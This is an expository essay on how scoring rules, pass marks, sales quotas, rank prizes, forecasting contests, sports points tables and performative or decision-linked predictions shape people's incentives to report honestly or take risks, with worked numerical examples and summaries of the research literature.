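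These results hold for exponential utility, under which a person's other wealth does not affect her attitude to risk. The best rules are V-shaped and, like other V-shaped rules, are not strictly proper.

### Outside stakes

An agent may gain or lose from the event itself. A risk-neutral agent ignores this stake when she reports, since her report does not change it, but a risk-averse agent can use the scoring rule as insurance.

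Suppose a farmer will have 300 if it rains and 100 if it stays dry, thinks the two equally likely and has Bernoulli's logarithmic utility. If a forecasters' club pays her 100 times her quadratic score, her best report is a 34.5% chance of rain, because reporting less than 50% earns her more in dry weather, when she is poorer. Under the binarized rule with a prize of 100, her best report falls further, to 29%, because the prize adds more than twice as much utility in dry weather as in rain.

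Smaller payments make the distortion worse. As they shrink towards zero, they do less to even out her wealth, so money remains three times as valuable to her in dry weather, and her report approaches 25%. By contrast, an agent whose other wealth is the same in both cases reports more honestly as the payments shrink.

Hossain and Okui acknowledge this limitation and cite a 1995 proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can elicit the probability from an agent with a stake in the event unless the designer knows her utility function completely. Laboratory experiments largely avoid the problem because subjects rarely care which ball is drawn from an urn. It is harder to avoid when an investor asks a company's employees about its prospects, since their jobs and savings may depend on how the company does.

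## Pass marks, quotas and prizes for rank

A pass mark turns a score into a reward with two levels. If the mark is 60, a candidate gets a certificate for scoring 60 but not for scoring 59. A candidate who only wants the certificate gains nothing from points above 60, so she should choose whatever gives her the best chance of reaching the mark. The curvature of her utility function doesn't matter because there are only two outcomes, as under the binarized rule.

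A pass mark can change how confident a candidate should be before she answers. Suppose an exam gives 1 point for a right answer, takes off 1 point for a wrong one and gives nothing for a blank. A candidate who values every point equally should answer when she is more than 50% sure. If she cares only about passing and is one point short with one question left, she should answer even if she is only 10% sure, because a blank means certain failure. If she already has exactly the pass mark, she should leave the question blank even if she is 90% sure, because a wrong answer would make her fail.

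### Reaching a fixed target

Suppose a gambler has $500, needs $1,000 and has no use for any smaller sum. She bets on red at American roulette, where 18 of the 38 pockets are red, so she wins each bet with probability 0.474. She keeps betting the same amount until she has $1,000 or nothing.

| Stake per bet | Chance of reaching $1,000 | Average number of bets | Average total staked |
|---|---|---|---|
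| $500 | **47.4%** | 1 | $500 |
| $100 | 37.1% | 24 | $2,450 |
| $50 | 25.9% | 92 | $4,590 |
| $10 | 0.5% | 940 | $9,400 |

A gambler who has $500 and needs $1,000 is much less likely to succeed with small bets than with large ones. The casino keeps an average of 5.3% of everything she stakes, and with small bets she stakes the same money many times over. With $50 bets, she stakes an average of $4,590 in total, so her average final fortune is $500 minus 5.3% of $4,590, or about $259. Because she ends with either $1,000 or nothing, her chance of success is that average divided by $1,000, or about 26%. She does best by staking as little as possible in total.

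The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that no strategy for such games does better than one they called bold play, provided each bet is more likely to lose than to win. In bold play, the gambler bets everything she has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less (Schweinsberg, *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*). With $250 she needs two wins in a row, which happen with probability 0.224. With $750 she bets $250, and if she loses she bets the remaining $500, for a total chance of 0.723.

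Bold play helps only when the odds are unfavourable. If 20 of the 38 pockets were red, she would reach her target 74.1% of the time with $50 bets but only 52.6% of the time with a single $500 bet, because repeated betting would work in her favour. At exactly even odds, every stake in the table would give her a 50% chance. Schweinsberg also shows that if the casino limits the size of each bet, staking as much as the limit allows is not always best.

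Once the gambler has $1,000 she should stop, even if someone offers her a bet at good odds. The same reversal occurs in less extreme cases. Suppose a student can prepare for an exam by revising the whole syllabus or only the topics she guesses will come up. The pass mark is 60, and her scores follow a normal distribution.

| Method | Weaker student: average score (standard deviation) | Chance of passing | Stronger student: average score (standard deviation) | Chance of passing |
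|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole syllabus | 55 (5) | 16% | 65 (5) | **84%** |
| Guessed topics | 53 (15) | **32%** | 63 (15) | 58% |

Guessing the topics lowers each student's score by 2 points on average. It doubles the weaker student's chance of passing, because she needs an unusually good result, but it lowers the stronger student's chance by 26 percentage points. An observer might conclude that one student likes risk and the other dislikes it, although both have the same goal.

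### Effort near the bar

A pass mark also affects when effort is worthwhile. Suppose a pupil's score varies around her expected score with a standard deviation of 10, and extra tuition would raise the expected score by 5 points. With a pass mark of 60, the value of the tuition depends on her expected score before the tuition.

| Expected score without tuition | Chance of passing without tuition | Chance of passing with tuition | Gain, percentage points |
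|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 |
| 50 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 |
| 60 | 50.0% | 69.1% | **19.1** |
| 70 | 84.1% | 93.3% | 9.2 |
| 80 | 97.7% | 99.4% | 1.7 |

A school that wants the highest average score can tutor any of these pupils with the same result, but one that wants the most passes should tutor only those near the pass mark, not the weakest or strongest.

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 gave American schools this incentive by judging them largely on how many pupils reached a set standard. In *Left Behind By Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) studied fifth-grade test scores in Chicago after the law took effect in 2002 and after a similar local reform in 1996. Using a difference-in-differences design, they found that reading and mathematics scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range. The weakest pupils did not improve in either subject, and the evidence of gains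 among the strongest was mixed.

Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that the choice of standard determines how much time teachers give to pupils of different abilities. They inferred this from scores, so other explanations are possible, such as new teaching materials that happened to suit average pupils. But accounts from schools support their conclusion. In slides on the study, Neal and Schanzenbach (2012) quote a press report in which staff describe being told to cross off the children who would never pass, then those who would pass if they took the test the next day. The slides also cite interviews by Booher-Jennings in Texas about how teachers changed their behaviour.

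Sales quotas create a similar step, because many companies pay a bonus to salespeople whose annual sales reach a target. A salesperson who is just short in December can work harder, offer discounts or persuade a customer to place January's order early. One who has already met the quota, or can no longer meet it, gains by delaying new orders until the next year.

The economist Paul Oyer tested for this in 1998 using sales data from American manufacturers. Companies end their fiscal years in different months, so he could separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of seasons. Sales were higher at the end of the fiscal year than in the middle, and lower at the beginning. Prices also varied over the fiscal year, as we would expect if salespeople offered discounts to meet their quotas.

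Company totals cannot show whether the extra sales came from harder work or from orders that salespeople moved, so later researchers followed individual salespeople. Misra and Nair found in 2011 that salespeople at a contact lens manufacturer worked less hard early in each pay period. Thomas Steenburgh concluded from an office equipment company's records that bonuses mainly made people work harder and led to little shifting of orders. A quota can therefore raise total effort, though much of it comes close to the deadline and from people who still have a realistic chance of the bonus.

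### When rivals set the bar

A prize for the highest score also requires a minimum score to win, but that minimum depends on what the rivals do. *New inequalities for probability functions in the two-person red-and-black game* (2018) analyses a simple case in which two gamblers play against each other and each wants to reach a target. It gives conditions under which bold play by one and timid play by the other form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

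A first-place prize in a forecasting contest removes the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule provides. Suppose three forecasters all believe that an event has probability 0.6. The one with the highest quadratic score wins the prize, and a random draw settles ties. If all three are honest, each wins a third of the time. If one reports 0.61 while the others stay honest, she has the highest score whenever the event happens. Her chance of winning rises to 60%, while her expected score falls by only 0.0001.

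The others can respond by reporting 0.62, and so on up to 1. But if all three report 1, one of them can do better by reporting slightly less, because she then wins alone if the event doesn't happen, which has probability 0.4. In one equilibrium of the three-way contest, two forecasters report 1 and each win 30% of the time, while the third reports 0 and wins 40% of the time. Someone who read only their reports would think they disagreed completely, though all three hold the same belief. With two forecasters, the equilibrium is for both to report 1.

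An honest forecaster may also have no chance of winning. In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) give an example in which an event has a true probability of 0.5 and Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice always loses, although she is by far the best forecaster. If she reported 0 or 1, she would win half the time.

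Lichtendahl and Winkler published the main analysis of this problem in 2007, in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*. In their model, a proper scoring rule determines two forecasters' pay, but each also cares about beating the other. They found that such a forecaster should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one she believes, whether her rival is honest or also competitive.

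A simplified version shows how the two motives combine. Suppose the rival's report is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the outcome. A forecaster with belief p who reports r beats the rival with probability

p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r).

This is her expected score under the linear rule, which makes agents report 0 or 1. If she receives A times her quadratic score and a bonus of B for winning, her best report is

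p + (B / 2A) × (2p − 1),

or the nearer end of the scale if this falls outside it. With a belief of 0.6 she reports 0.7 when the bonus equals A, and 1 when it is four times as large.

If a decision maker takes such reports at face value, he will think the forecaster is overconfident, because events she puts at 70% happen only 60% of the time. Lichtendahl and Winkler show how he can correct for the exaggeration, but he needs to know how much she cares about winning. He may also lose some information. When the bonus equals A in this example, she reports every belief of 0.75 or more as 1, so he cannot recover which of those beliefs she held.

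Competition sometimes favors moderate reports over extreme ones. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) considers a quantity that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If two forecasters report the mean of 0.5, a third does best by reporting slightly more or slightly less. She then wins almost half the time, whereas she would win only a quarter of the time by reporting 0.

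A forecaster who is ahead has reason to be cautious, like a student who expects to pass. Suppose she leads her only rival by 0.03 points with one question to go. She believes the event has probability 0.7 and expects the rival to report 0.9. If she reports 0.7 and the event happens, the rival gains 0.08 points on her and wins. If she also reports 0.9, she keeps her lead and wins whether or not the event happens. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) shows that this motive can persist however many events there are, because the best forecaster can raise her chance of winning by reporting more moderate probabilities. It also shows that two contestants will be nearly honest if they are uncertain enough about each other's ability and about the outcomes.

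### Evidence from forecasting contests

The clearest evidence of such behaviour is a winner's own account. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won the annual contest to forecast American college basketball games on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. According to Witkowski and colleagues, he later explained that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of a top-five finish and a prize. His account shows that a serious contestant thought the effort worthwhile, though one win cannot establish that his method beats honest forecasting.

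In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) used simulations to estimate how much a forecaster can gain by distorting her forecasts. They placed a perfect forecaster in a tournament against 30 others, with five questions about quantities, scored by the rule of the forecasting website Metaculus. When she reported the true distributions, she finished in the top three 13.46% of the time, not much more than the 10% or so expected from luck alone. Distorting one forecast raised her chance to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%.

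These are the best results from many distortions Sempere and Lawsen tried, each in 5,000 simulated tournaments, so they probably overstate the gain a little. The benefit of distorting a single forecast shrank considerably after about 10 questions. Long tournaments therefore seem safer than short ones, although the result on hedging shows that length alone does not guarantee honesty.

Exaggerated forecasts on a real platform need not come from competition for rank. Sempere and Lawsen point out that the rule on Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, averaged a forecaster's quadratic loss over the time a question stayed open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, which would close the question. Otherwise the question stays open for the rest of the year and resolves as "no". An early forecast then counts for the whole score if the event happens, but for only 2/52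 of it if it doesn't. The best early report is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) ≈ 0.74.

Early forecasts of the chance that Thailand's prime minister would leave office were too high in roughly this way, but Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone inflated them deliberately.

Ranking people by their average score also affects which questions they answer. A forecaster who knows that an event has probability q expects a quadratic loss of q × (1 − q). If her average loss so far is 0.09, she should skip every question with a probability between 10% and 90%, because she would expect answering to worsen her average even if she knew the exact probability. A platform that ranks people this way can lose its best forecasters' answers to the most uncertain questions.

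Competitors also have little reason to share what they know. Sempere and Lawsen found that five of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they forecast. One top-ten forecaster reported commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. Sempere and Lawsen did not compare Metaculus with a similar platform without rankings, so some of this silence may simply reflect the effort of writing comments.

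Professional economic forecasters also face the opposite pressure. A bank's economist attracts less criticism for being wrong along with everyone else than for being wrong alone, so she may move her forecast towards the consensus. Her published forecast may be too extreme or too moderate, depending on how much she values the fame of being right compared with avoiding the embarrassment of being wrong.

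Exaggeration can even help someone who averages the forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and co-authors in which each forecaster has some private information and some that everybody shares. In this model, a simple average of honest reports gives the shared information too much weight, and the average of competitive reports is more accurate. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better methods of combining forecasts consistently outperform simple averages in practice and can use honest reports.

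### A lottery that restores honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that honest reporting cannot be strictly the best strategy in any contest that picks its winner without chance. With a single yes-or-no event and the rivals' reports held fixed, each report a forecaster could make has one of four results: it always wins, never wins, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it doesn't. She has infinitely many possible reports, so at least two must have the same result. If one of them is her true belief, she has no reason to prefer it to the other.

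Their solution is a lottery in which better scores earn better chances. A forecaster's chance cannot simply be her score divided by the total of all scores, because that total depends on the outcome. Suppose she believes an event has probability 0.5 and her only rival reports 1. With quadratic scores, the honest report would give her a 71% chance of the prize, but a report of 0.8 would give her 74%. If the event doesn't happen, the rival scores zero and she wins whatever she reported, so her report affects her chance only if the event happens.

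The mechanism of Witkowski and colleagues, called ELF (Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism), adds and subtracts instead. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, a forecaster wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others).

The chances are never negative and always add up to 1. Her report affects only her own score in the formula, so she maximises her chance by maximising her expected score. If the rule is strictly proper, she can do that only by reporting honestly. The subtraction comes from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), which subtracted the average payment to the other forecasters from each forecaster's payment.

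For the three forecasters who believe 0.6, the lottery removes the gain from exaggerating. The table assumes that the other two are honest.

| Report | Chance of winning if the highest score wins | Chance of winning under ELF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 33.3% | **33.333%** |
| 0.61 | **60%** | 33.330% |
| 1 | **60%** | 28.0% |

The lottery also gives Alice a chance against Bob and Charlie. With quadratic scores, she wins 38.7% of the time if she reports her true belief of 0.5, and they each win 30.7% of the time. If she reported 1 instead, her chance would fall to 30.3%.

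A forecaster does best to report honestly whatever she thinks of her rivals, even if she believes they know more than she does. As under the binarized rule, she doesn't have to be risk-neutral, but the scores must be bounded. She must also care only about the prize, so one who would also enjoy finishing with the highest score might still exaggerate.

A drawback of ELF is that the best forecaster often loses. With n contestants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so a perfect forecaster among 100 contestants wins at most 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for one event and two forecasters, under mild conditions, no other mechanism that makes honest reporting optimal selects the better forecaster more often.

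A second version, I-ELF, does better when there are many independent events. The organiser holds a separate lottery for each event, awards one point to the winner and gives the prize to whoever collects the most points. A contestant who is behind cannot gain by gambling on a very high score, because each event is worth only one point and an honest report gives her the best chance of winning that point. As the number of events grows, the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches 1.

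This argument requires that learning the outcome of one event would not change the contestants' beliefs about another. Election results in neighbouring states would violate this, because the same swing in opinion can decide several of them. The organiser must also collect all forecasts before drawing the winners, or contestants could adjust their strategies to the standings.

I-ELF needs a great many events, even when they are independent. Frongillo and colleagues proved that the number grows roughly in proportion to n × log n, where n is the number of contestants. This is a large improvement on the earlier bound, which grew with the square of n. Suppose an organiser with 100 contestants wants a 95% chance of choosing someone whose expected quadratic score is within 0.1 of the best. By Frongillo and colleagues' formula, about 1,500 events would be enough for an ordinary highest-score contest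 if everyone were honest. The corresponding guarantee for I-ELF requires about 444,000. For comparison, Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest had 442 contestants and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events.

Frongillo and colleagues therefore propose allowing reports that differ slightly from contestants' beliefs. They adapt a family of machine learning methods to draw the winner at random, with chances that change smoothly with the scores, so a small change in one report can no longer decide the contest. Any report further than a chosen distance from a contestant's belief gives her a lower chance of winning than some other report would, whatever her rivals do. The number of events needed then grows only with the logarithm of n, as it does when everyone is honest. For a contest of realistic size, this is better than requiring exact honesty, provided contestants accept a winner chosen partly by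 chance.

### Points tables

A sports championship with many races usually gives points for each finishing position and adds them up. The gaps between positions then determine how much risk a competitor should take. Suppose a Formula One driver is in second place and can either stay there or attack the leader. If the attack succeeds she finishes first, and if it fails she drops to third. To maximise her expected points, she should attack when her chance of success is greater than

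(second − third) / (first − third).

This is the same formula as the confidence threshold for answering an exam question, with second place corresponding to leaving the question blank. Formula One has changed its points table several times, and each table gives different thresholds.

| Seasons | Points for the first four places | Second place: ends up first or third | Second place: ends up first or scores nothing | Third place: ends up second or fourth |
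|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–1990 | 9-6-4-3 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1991–2002 | 10-6-4-3 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 2003–2009 | 10-8-6-5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Since 2010 | 25-18-15-12 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

The 10-8-6 table gave a driver in second place little reason to attack, because she gained only 2 points by winning and lost 2 by dropping to third. Under 25-18-15 she gains 7 or loses 3, so she should attack when her chance of success exceeds 30%. If a failed attack would end in a crash, however, she needs a 72% chance. The current table also gives the driver in third place less reason to attack than the earlier ones did.

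Some theorists prefer geometric tables, in which each gap between adjacent places is a fixed multiple k of the gap below it. At every position, risking one place to gain one is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above 1/(1 + k). This threshold is one half when the gaps are equal and one third when each gap is twice the one below it.

*A comparative study of scoring systems by simulations* (2021) compares the four Formula One tables with geometric ones, using results from ten recent seasons. Organisers don't want a driver to secure the title long before the season ends, or to become champion without winning a race. Steep tables make an early title more likely, while flat tables make a champion without a win more likely. *Tournament design* (2024), a research review, reports that the current Formula One table is a reasonable compromise and performs about as well as the geometric ones.

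The simulations take the drivers' results as given, so they cannot show how drivers would respond to a different table. The study suggests that the steep tables used between 2007 and 2019 gave drivers strong incentives to take risks to win, and the thresholds support this for the current table. But under the 10-8-6 table, which was still in use until 2009, a driver in second place had less reason to attack than in any other period compared.

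Near the end of a season, the championship adds another step. Suppose a driver starts the last race 8 points ahead of her only rival for the title and is running second behind that rival. If they finish in that order, the rival gains 7 points and the driver wins the title by one. An attack that drops her to third would lose her the title, so she should stay second even if the attack has a 90% chance of success. If she had started the race 5 points behind, second place would be worth no more to her than third, and she should attack however slim her chances.

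### Risk and effort in tournaments

In many workplaces, employees compete for one promotion or bonus, and they choose both how hard to work and how much risk to take. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) adds the choice of risk to the standard economic model of such contests, which Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen introduced in 1981. Hvide finds only one equilibrium, in which the contestants take too much risk and put in little effort.

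In a contest for rank, someone who works less can recover much of her lost chance of winning by taking more risk. Suppose two salespeople have normally distributed results with a standard deviation of 10, and one works less, so that her average falls 10 points behind. Her chance of winning drops from 50% to 24%. If she also switches to risky deals that raise her standard deviation to 40, her chance is 40%, only 10 percentage points lower than if she had kept working as hard as her rival. Her rival can reason the same way. Once both results depend mostly on luck, extra effort hardly affects who wins, so neither has much reason to work hard.

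Hvide shows that an employer can reverse this by giving the highest reward to the contestant with the most moderate result. Contestants can then settle on high effort and low risk, because an extreme result in either direction loses. He suggests this may help explain workplace norms that seem to promote mediocrity. He also thinks excessive risk-taking may explain why companies do not tie executives' pay more closely to their performance relative to rivals, even though such comparisons would remove the effects of industry-wide luck.

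Hvide's argument is theoretical, and the evidence from other settings bears mainly on the choice of risk. Investors tend to move their money into the funds with the best annual results, so fund managers compete for rank. Brown, Harlow and Starks found in 1996 that American mutual funds lagging at mid-year increased their risk more in the second half than funds that were ahead. The pattern disappeared when Jeffrey Busse later used daily instead of monthly returns. American car racing is closer to Hvide's setting, because drivers choose both their effort and their risk. Becker and Huselid found in 1992 that larger gaps between prizes led to better performances but also to more dangerous driving. The more dangerous driving fits Hvide's model better than the improved performance does. A driver can take only so much risk before she crashes, so luck never outweighs effort as completely as it can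 in the model.

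## Forecasters who can influence the outcome

The standard theory of proper scoring rules leaves out forecasters who can influence the outcome. An engineer who forecasts whether her own project will finish on time, for example, can change the outcome by working harder or neglecting the job, and a newspaper that forecasts a run on a bank can cause one. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that when McCarthy described these rules in 1956, he assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying her could influence the event.

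### The reward for predictability

Under the quadratic score, an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.75 for an event with probability 0.5, but 0.9525 for one with probability 0.95 or 0.05. Suppose the engineer thinks her project has an even chance of finishing on time. She can raise the chance to 95% by working through her holidays or, more easily, lower it to 5% by deleting a few files. Either would raise her expected score by 0.2025.

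Other strictly proper rules have the same weakness, because the value function G is strictly convex. This convexity gives an agent an incentive to learn about the event, but it also makes G higher at one or both ends than at any point in between. An agent who can settle the event either way therefore gains by doing so in at least one direction.

An honest report can also create a motive to influence the outcome. If the engineer believes the project has a 40% chance of finishing on time and reports this, she will score 0.64 if it finishes on time and 0.84 if it is late, so after reporting she gains from a delay.

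Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, looked for rules without this fault. They call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no incentive to harm the principal, meaning the person who pays them. For a yes-or-no event that the principal wants to happen, this requires

S(r, 1) ≥ S(r, 0)

for every report r. The difference between the two scores is the slope of G, so G must never fall as success becomes more likely.

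The quadratic score fails this test, but removing one term fixes it. The score equals 2xr − r², where x is 1 for success and 0 for failure, plus a point whenever the project fails. That point doesn't affect what the forecaster reports, but it does affect which outcome she wants. Without it, G(p) is p².

| Chance of success | Expected quadratic score | Expected score under 2xr − r² |
|---|---|---|
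| 0.05 | 0.9525 | 0.0025 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.9525 | 0.9025 |

Under the new rule the engineer still does best to report her true belief, and now she also wants the project to succeed.

Aligning several forecasters costs more than aligning one. Many prediction markets pay each forecaster the score of her report minus the score of the report before it, so the total payment doesn't depend on the number of forecasters. Suppose the last report was 80% and an employee lowers it to 60%. Even under 2xr − r², she gains 0.28 if the project fails and loses 0.12 if it succeeds, so she has a reason to sabotage it. Paying everyone her full score would remove that reason, but the total payment would grow with each new forecaster. Shi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a principal-aligned mechanism with n forecasters can cost more than an ordinary one by a factor that grows in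 proportion to n.

### Forecasts that change what people do

A forecaster who takes no part in the project can still influence an event if people react to her forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses f(r) for the probability of the event after she publishes the forecast r. If f(r) = r, the event has exactly the probability she stated, so the forecast is self-fulfilling and is called a fixed point. The paper treats fixed points as the standard of honesty because any other forecast differs from what she believes after making it.

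In their example, readers of a newspaper use its forecast of a bank run to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is

f(r) = r − 1.5 × (r − 0.1) × (r − 0.6) × (r − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The table adds the expected quadratic score for several forecasts.

| Forecast of a run | Resulting chance of a run | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.919 |
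| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.922 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.910 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.760 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.910 |
| 1 | 0.946 | **0.946** |

The forecaster scores best by announcing that a bank run is certain, which makes the probability of a run 94.6%. A forecast of 10% would be accurate and would probably save the bank.

To see why accurate forecasts lose, consider a small increase in r. Her expected score changes at the rate

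(f(r) − r) × G″(r) + f′(r) × G′(r),

where f′(r) is the effect of the forecast on the event. The first term is the usual incentive for accuracy, and it is zero at a fixed point. The second is the gain from moving the event. At a fixed point only the second term remains, so she can do better by changing her report unless her influence or the slope of G happens to be zero there. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report is almost never a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

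Setting the rate to zero gives the gap between the best report and the truth:

r − f(r) = f′(r) × G′(r) / G″(r).

Under the quadratic score, the best report r and the resulting probability f(r) satisfy r − f(r) = f′(r) × (r − 0.5). Suppose a website forecasts whether a fundraising campaign will reach its target, and each percentage point it adds to the forecast raises the chance of success by 0.2 points. If a forecast of 70% would make the true chance 70%, the best report is 76.7%, which raises the true chance to 71.3%. In general, if adding a point to the forecast moves the probability by at most L points, the gap between the report and the true probability is at most L/2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Here that bound is 0.1, or 10 percentage points, and the actual gap is 5.3 points.

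A rule with more curvature relative to its slope gives a smaller gap. If G(p) = e^(Kp), then G′/G″ is 1/K, so the gap is at most L/K. With K = 20, the fundraising forecast would be within 1 percentage point of the truth. But a small misreport would lower the forecaster's expected score about 22,000 times as much at a belief of 75% as at 25%, so she would have almost no reason to be careful at the lower end. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule that guarantees such a small gap has this problem, because the differences in stakes grow exponentially as the permitted gap shrinks. If there are several fixed points, such a rule also favours either the highest or the lowest. For a bank run, a designer should choose a version that favours the lowest.

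With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the gap between the best report and the resulting probabilities arbitrarily small. When the forecast has little influence, the smallest gap a designer can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to that influence. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random influence functions with five outcomes and the quadratic score, and found an average Euclidean distance of 0.10 between the best report and the resulting probabilities. Because the functions were linear and arbitrary, this indicates that large errors are possible, but not how common they are in real forecasting.

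Changing how the forecaster chooses her report works better than changing the rule. Suppose she ignores her own influence and repeatedly publishes the probability that her last forecast produced. For the fundraising campaign, a first forecast of 50% leads to 66%, then 69.2%, then 69.8%, approaching 70%. In the bank example, any first forecast below 60% leads to 10% and any above it leads to 90%. In each case the forecasts converge to a fixed point, where they are accurate. A prediction market with many small traders has a similar effect, because no trader has enough influence to gain much by exploiting it. Audits might also help. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) added them to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

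### Advice that decides the action

Forecasts often influence events through a single decision. Suppose a manager will hire one of two developers and asks an adviser for each one's chance of finishing a project on time. The manager hires whoever has the higher forecast and scores only that forecast, since nobody will know how the other would have done. The adviser believes developer A has a 60% chance and developer B a 5% chance.

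| Report for A | Report for B | Manager hires | Expected quadratic score | Expected score under 2xr − r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.05 | A | 0.76 | **0.36** |
| 0 | 0.05 | B | **0.9525** | 0.0025 |

Under the quadratic score, the forecaster does best by claiming that A is hopeless, so that the manager hires B and she can correctly predict B's failure. Her forecast for B is honest, and the manager can never test her false forecast for A because A isn't hired.

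Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first analysed this problem formally in 2010. They showed that if the decision maker always picks the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule can be strictly proper, because some changes to the forecasts for rejected actions affect neither the decision nor the score. For a single adviser they proposed the rule 2xr − r². It rewards her for getting the better developer hired and for reporting that developer's chance honestly, although she could report any number below 60% for B without changing her score. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) extended the result to more than two outcomes and to other ways of choosing an action.

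The repair fails in a market that pays for improvements on the previous forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues give an example in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. The market forecast is 60% for candidate A and 80% for candidate B, while an expert believes the chances are 70% and 80%. If she corrects only A's forecast, the manager still hires B and she earns nothing. If she also lowers B's forecast to 65%, the manager hires A, and she expects to gain 0.01 with quadratic scores.

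A forecaster can also profit by exaggerating. In an example by Othman and Sandholm, market forecasts put the chance of success at 80% for one action and 30% for another, and a trader believes the second figure should be 75%. She can profit only if the decision maker chooses the second action, so she raises its forecast to 81%. Later traders who share her beliefs gain nothing by correcting it, so the forecast can stay wrong.

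Chen and colleagues solve the problem by having the manager sometimes choose at random. Every action must have some chance of being chosen, and the manager divides the score for the chosen action by that chance. For example, if she hires the developer with the better forecast with 90% probability and the other developer with 10% probability, she divides the score by 0.9 when she hires the first and by 0.1 when she hires the second.

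| Report for B | Chance that the manager hires A | Expected gain from A's forecast | Expected gain from B's forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10% | 0.1 × 0.01/0.1 = 0.01 | 0 | **0.01** |
| 0.65 | 90% | 0.9 × 0.01/0.9 = 0.01 | 0.1 × (−0.0225)/0.1 = −0.0225 | −0.0125 |

The chance of selection cancels out, so the expert can no longer gain by steering the decision, and a false forecast for B costs her money. Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can be strictly proper only if every action has some chance of selection. Random selection alone is not enough, as Chen and Kash show with a market in which each action's chance of selection is proportional to its forecast. The scoring rule is strictly proper for a single adviser, but a trader who agrees with the market's forecasts of 80% and 70% does best to change both to 75%, which makes them useless for choosing between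 the actions.

The method is poorly suited to decisions where mistakes matter. In the example, the manager hires the worse developer a tenth of the time, which lowers the average chance of finishing on time by 1 percentage point. If she reduces this to one time in a thousand, she must multiply the score by 1,000 when it happens, and her possible losses grow without limit as the chance approaches zero. She must also follow the draw when it selects an action that every expert advised against. This might be acceptable to a company choosing between small advertising campaigns, but not to a government choosing between wars and treaties.

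### Selling the adviser a share

*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, examines what scoring rules can achieve when the principal does not choose randomly. An adviser recommends an action and forecasts its results, and the principal always follows the recommendation. Suppose a firm can choose one of three projects with returns between $0 and $100 million. The quadratic score in the table is 1 minus the quadratic loss over all outcomes.

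| Project | Return | Average return | Expected quadratic score | Expected score under the share rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | $40 million for certain | $40 million | **1** | 0.16 |
| Risky | $0 or $100 million, equally likely | $50 million | 0.5 | **0.25** |
| Solid | $50 million for certain | $50 million | **1** | **0.25** |

When Steady and Risky are the only options, the quadratic score leads the adviser to recommend Steady because she can predict its outcome perfectly, even though Risky earns more on average.

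Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, apart from degenerate cases, the rules that make honest recommendations optimal all amount to giving or selling the adviser shares in the project. In the table, a share pays 1 if the project returns $100 million and proportionally less for smaller returns. The firm offers shares at the same range of prices as the bookmaker's contracts behind the quadratic score, and the adviser buys all those priced below r, her estimate of a share's average value. If each share ends up being worth y, her profit is 2ry − r². The same rule made the engineer want her project to succeed, but here it is applied to a return instead of a yes-or-no event. Owning shares makes the adviser want the firm to choose the best project, and the number she buys shows how much she expects it to earn.

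A fixed gift of shares would also lead the adviser to recommend the best project, but the firm would learn nothing about the expected return. She must never hold a negative number of shares, because she would then profit from recommending the worst project. If the firm consults several experts, it therefore cannot let them sell shares short, which is a way of betting that the project will do badly.

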